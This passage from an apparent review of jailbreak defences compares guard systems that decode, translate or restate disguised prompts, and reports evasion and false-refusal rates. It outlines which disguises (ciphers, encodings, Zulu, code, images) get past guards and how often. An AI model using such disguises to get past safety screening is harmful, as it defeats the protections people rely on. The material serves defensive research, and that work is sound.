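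### Decoding before screening

If an encoding follows a known rule, the defence can reverse it before embedding the prompt. Reflex-Guard does this for a common binary-to-text encoding. It searches the prompt for encoded strings, decodes them, adds a marker to show they were decoded, and embeds the result. The classifier caught 7 of 100 encoded harmful prompts without decoding and all 100 with it. The average probability of harm it assigned them rose from 0.09 to 0.63.

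The encoder and classifier were the same in both tests, so the improvement came from the new input. But the test included no harmless encoded prompts, and the marker could have raised the score by itself. Deciding what to decode is also difficult. The published rule matches any four consecutive characters from the encoding's alphabet, so it matches ordinary words such as "fern". The working system presumably uses a stricter rule.

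*DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) covers three kinds of disguise and uses a guard model instead of sentence embeddings. The system first tries to reverse the binary-to-text encoding. If that fails, a program identifies the prompt's language, and the system translates the prompt if it is in Zulu. Otherwise, the system tries every possible letter shift until the program identifies the result as English. For "Ipx pgufo tipvme J xbufs b gfso?", 25 of the 26 possible shifts give nonsense, and one gives "How often should I water a fern?" The guard, a version of Llama Guard 3 with some further training, then screens the recovered text.

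The share of harmful prompts that the system blocked was much higher than for the unmodified guard:

| Form of the prompt | Llama Guard 3 | DecipherGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Binary-to-text encoding | 2.6% | 98.7% |
| Letter-shift cipher | 4.8% | 84.9% |
| Zulu | 32.7% | 76.3% |

Further training also contributed to the improvement, and by more than decoding did. Across all ten attack methods in the study, the unmodified guard blocked 57.7% of prompts. Decoding alone raised this to 76.2%, further training alone to 92.3%, and both together to 94.1%. Once the guard had the extra training, decoding added less than two percentage points on average.

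That training used only harmful prompts, in the same ten forms as the test, so DecipherGuard might have learned to treat those forms as signs of harm. HaloGuard's classifier did this with Chinese before its developers translated harmless prompts too. DecipherGuard flagged only 1.1% of 2,000 harmless prompts, but all of these were in plain English. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested harmless prompts that are encoded or not in English. If a Zulu speaker asked about ferns, getting an answer would depend on both the translation and a guard whose Zulu training examples were all harmful.

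Both systems work from a fixed list of ways to disguise a prompt, so neither could turn the soil-moisture problem back into the fern question. A defence against reformulations needs a model that can interpret the prompt.

### Embedding a description of the strategy

*Beyond Surface-Level Patterns* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents EDDF, a system that uses a language model to write a short description of how each prompt tries to get its answer, then embeds that description. To build the database, the model lists the strategies in each known attack prompt and combines them into a description such as "hides a request by having the reader take on a role". Checks then remove refusals, invented strategies and descriptions that repeat the harmful details, and the system embeds and stores the remaining descriptions.

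An incoming prompt goes through these steps:

1. The language model describes the prompt's strategy in the same way.
2. The encoder embeds the description, and the system computes its cosine similarity to the stored descriptions.
3. If any similarity exceeds 0.5, the system retrieves the five closest descriptions and the attack prompts they came from.
4. The language model judges the incoming prompt with those examples in front of it. If step 3 found no match, the model judges the prompt without them.

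The letter-shifted fern question might get the description "replaces each letter to hide a question". This is ordinary English, so the encoder can handle it, and it would be close to the description of almost any other cipher. The approach can therefore connect two prompts that have no words in common. *Spider-Sense* (2026), a defence for AI agents, also stores short descriptions of attack strategies.

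Xiang and colleagues applied eight attack methods, including ciphers and code, to a set of known attacks. Against EDDF, 5.71% of the resulting prompts succeeded, and EDDF wrongly flagged 2.18% of harmless prompts. The rates for the plain embedding baseline, a classifier trained on embeddings of attack prompts, were 44.69% and 12.27%. Unlike the tests of Reflex-Guard and DecipherGuard, this one included harmless requests disguised with similar methods, which makes the low false positive rate more convincing.

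Most of the improvement came from the language model's final judgement. When the researchers removed that step and flagged every prompt whose closest match scored above the threshold, attack success rose to 35.41% and false positives to 36.29%. This is expected when embeddings represent strategies. The similarity score can't separate an encoded question about ferns from an encoded harmful request if both have the same description.

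The descriptions also helped. When the system searched with the raw prompts instead but kept the final judgement, both rates were about 22%. In this design, the embeddings mainly select useful examples for a model that then reads the prompt itself.

The results also depend on that model. The low rates came from Qwen-Plus, a commercial model. With two smaller models, attack success was about 25%, and false positives were 13% and 17%. Xiang and colleagues also tried seven combinations of similarity threshold and number of retrieved examples. The best had an attack success rate of 5.71%, and the other six had rates of 9% to 12%. If they chose the best combination using the same prompts on which they report results, 5.71% is probably somewhat optimistic. They also say EDDF can't defend against attack strategies missing from its database.

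### Distance from normal traffic as a trigger

A defence could also look for prompts unlike its normal traffic. It would embed a large sample of ordinary prompts, measure how far each new prompt is from its nearest neighbours in that sample, and send the most distant ones for closer inspection, which might be decoding, a slower guard or human review. Low similarity would lead only to another check, so the defence wouldn't need to assume that unusual prompts are harmful.

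Using sentence embeddings to defend against encoded prompts is still a proposal. The closest tested systems take their measurements inside the target model. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes a detector that tracks a prompt's nearest harmless neighbours through the model's layers, and Farzam and colleagues compared framing vectors from the model with a harmless reference set. Ahmed and colleagues recommend sending prompts with borderline scores to a slower judge, but they didn't test this, and their scores measure the probability of harm, not how unusual an embedding is.

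DecipherGuard's evaluation included a related method, perplexity filtering, which flags text that a language model finds hard to predict. It flagged 28.7% of the attack prompts and 26.8% of the harmless ones, so it barely separated the two groups, and its threshold was supposed to keep false alarms within 1%. Embedding distance might work better, but this result suggests that a threshold for "unusual" text may fail on a new collection of prompts.

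The main cost would fall on people whose ordinary messages look unusual to the encoder, such as those who send mathematics or code or write in a minority language. Imagine a service that receives 980,000 common prompts a day, 20,000 harmless but unusual ones, and 100 encoded harmful ones. Suppose that the trigger selects 1% of the common prompts and 90% of the other two groups:

| Prompts | Received | Sent for inspection |
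|---|---|---|
| Common | 980,000 | 9,800 |
| Harmless but unusual | 20,000 | 18,000 |
| Encoded and harmful | 100 | 90 |

Only 90 of the 27,890 inspected prompts, or about 0.3%, are harmful. If the inspection wrongly refuses one in ten of the harmless prompts it checks, people with unusual prompts get a refusal 9% of the time, and everyone else 0.1% of the time. Even with no wrongful refusals, people with unusual prompts would regularly wait several seconds longer for an answer.

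Adding plenty of real mathematics, code and minority-language text to the reference sample would reduce this unfairness. It would also make some encoded prompts harder to find, because a harmful request written as a mathematics problem will probably be close to genuine mathematics problems and no longer look unusual. The trigger seems better suited to ciphers, which have fewer legitimate uses, than to reformulations.

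### Restating the request and screening it twice

In a July 2026 study, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested the kind of inspection such a trigger could start, but they applied it to every prompt and used no embeddings. They combined five guards with two target models that accept text and images, and encoded 100 harmful requests in eleven ways. Five of the encodings produced text, including mathematics, code and a classical language, and six placed the request in an image.

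The defence has up to three stages:

1. The target model transcribes any text in an image.
2. The target model restates the underlying request in plain English without answering it, and the guard screens the restatement.
3. In the strictest version, the guard also screens the transcript or the original text, and the system blocks the prompt if either version looks harmful.

If the prompt passes, the target model answers it in its original form. The target model is a practical choice of decoder because it is unlikely to give a useful answer to a prompt it can't decode. The process took about 1.9 times as long as using a guard alone.

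Transcription helped far more than restatement. With one guard and target model, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that transcripts of the six image encodings kept 79.6% of the original request's content words, while restatements kept 39.6%. The guard blocked 92% of the harmful prompts when it screened the transcript and about 69% when it screened the restatement.

The recall figures don't measure how much of the meaning survived. "What moisture routine suits this houseplant?" shares no content words with the fern question but asks for something similar. Still, the fall in blocking suggests that the restatements lost wording that the guard relied on.

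Restatement caused a particular problem with code. Llama Guard 3 blocked 94% of harmful requests in code form when it screened the code directly, but only 21% after the first target model had restated them. It also blocked 61% of harmless requests in code form, compared with 10% of the same requests in plain text, a difference that people who regularly ask for help with programs would notice.

The table shows the results for two of the guards with the first target model. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests for which at least one of the eleven encodings succeeded, followed by the share of harmless requests that the system refused:

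| Defence | WildGuard | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 77% / 48% | 66% / 29% |
| Guard with restatement | 68% / 62% | 78% / 33% |
| Guard with restatement and second screening | 43% / 83% | 49% / 36% |

Without any guard, the figures were 89% and 26%. The second screening reduced attack success for all five guards on both target models, but it also increased refusals of harmless requests in every case. In each of the 30 configurations, more than 40% of attacks succeeded or the system refused at least 70% of harmless requests. Adding a defence that paraphrases the prompt several times and takes a vote lowered attack success to 30% in one test, but the system still refused 84% of harmless requests.

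The refusal rates would be lower in ordinary use, because the harmless requests came from a benchmark of borderline cases that models often refuse by mistake. The second target model refused 60% of them even without a guard. The 40% line is also imprecise, because each attack success rate has a margin of error of eight to ten percentage points, and rewording the restatement instruction moved one result from 45% to 28%. The reworded version also refused far more harmless requests, so the trade-off remained.

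### Why success across all encodings matters

An average over encodings can make a defence look much stronger than it is. With the best single guard, the average encoding succeeded on only 17% to 20% of harmful requests. At least one of the eleven succeeded on 66% of requests for one target model and 82% for the other. The second measure is the union over encodings:

> union success rate = requests for which at least one encoding succeeds / all requests

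If three encodings each succeed on one of four requests, their average success rate is 25%. The union, meaning the share of requests on which at least one encoding succeeds, is also 25% if all three succeed on the same request, but 75% if each succeeds on a different one. Someone who wants a particular harmful answer can try several encodings and needs only one to work, so the union is closer than the average to the risk to a deployed system.

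Different encodings tend to succeed on different requests. If each of eleven encodings succeeded on 18% of requests independently, the union would be 1 − 0.82¹¹, or about 89%. The measured values of 66% and 82% are lower, which suggests that some requests are easier than others in almost any form, but they are far above the average. A defence can also improve on one measure and get worse on the other. When the researchers strengthened the paraphrase-and-vote defence, the average fell from 23.5% to 22.0%, while the union rose from 81% to 83%. Both changes are small and may be due to chance.

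The union can only grow as researchers add encodings, so union rates from studies with different sets of encodings aren't comparable. It also accumulates the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly called 2% of harmless answers harmful, and the errors were independent, eleven attempts would produce at least one false success for about 20% of requests. A single encoding can also have a large influence. Restatement alone produced no statistically reliable improvement in the union for any of the ten pairs of guard and target model, but it did for nine of them when the researchers left out the code encoding.

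For harmless requests, the average refusal rate is usually the better measure. A person with a question about ferns will normally send it in one form, so only the refusal rate for that form matters to them.

### Finding gaps in a guard's training and test data

Embeddings may be more useful for improving a guard than for deciding whether to block a prompt. A developer can embed the guard's training data and a sample of new prompts, then find the closest harmful and harmless training examples for each new prompt:

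| Closest training examples | Possible problem |
|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless examples are both close | None obvious from the data |
| Only harmful examples are close | False alarms on harmless prompts of this kind |
| Only harmless examples are close | Missed harmful prompts of this kind |
| No examples are close | Unpredictable results |

HaloGuard's early training data would have fallen into the second row for Chinese. The 60 structured prompts that Reflex-Guard missed might have fallen into the third or fourth. An error in this kind of search does much less harm than an error in a filter, because it leads a developer to examine some data and doesn't refuse anyone's request. It also helps here that embeddings tend to group texts by format, because the developer is looking for missing formats.

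The encoder can hide some gaps in the guard's training data. If its tokeniser doesn't support several decorative alphabets, prompts written in them can get similar embeddings, and a few training examples in one alphabet will then seem to cover them all. Developers should therefore also count the training examples by language and encoding. They still need to test the guard on each kind of prompt, because it can misclassify a prompt even when its training data includes similar ones.

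Zhang, Feng and colleagues provide an example of a thorough test of one format. They ran two guards on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, with the same plain-text and wrapper-only controls as the refusal study by Zhang, Xu and colleagues. Neither guard blocked more than two of the 100 harmful requests when these were written in cipher. The plain-text control was important because the guards differed by 22 percentage points in how often they blocked harmless requests even without encoding.

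They also checked whether length alone could explain a guard's decisions. If a guard blocked 60 of the 200 prompts, for example, they compared it with a rule that blocked the 60 longest or the 60 shortest. A guard that separates harmful from harmless prompts no better than this rule may be responding to length. A developer could use the same set of conditions to test any format that an embedding search finds missing.

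Embeddings can also reveal overlap between training and test data, which makes a guard look better than it is. Pairs with a cosine similarity close to 1 are likely to be copies or light rewordings, and the developer can remove them from the test set. This check can miss the same request in different forms, because its ciphertext can have a low similarity to its Zulu or plain English version. DecipherGuard's training and test sets contained some overlap of this kind. To prevent it, developers need to record which original each encoded prompt came from and keep all versions of a request on the same side of the split.
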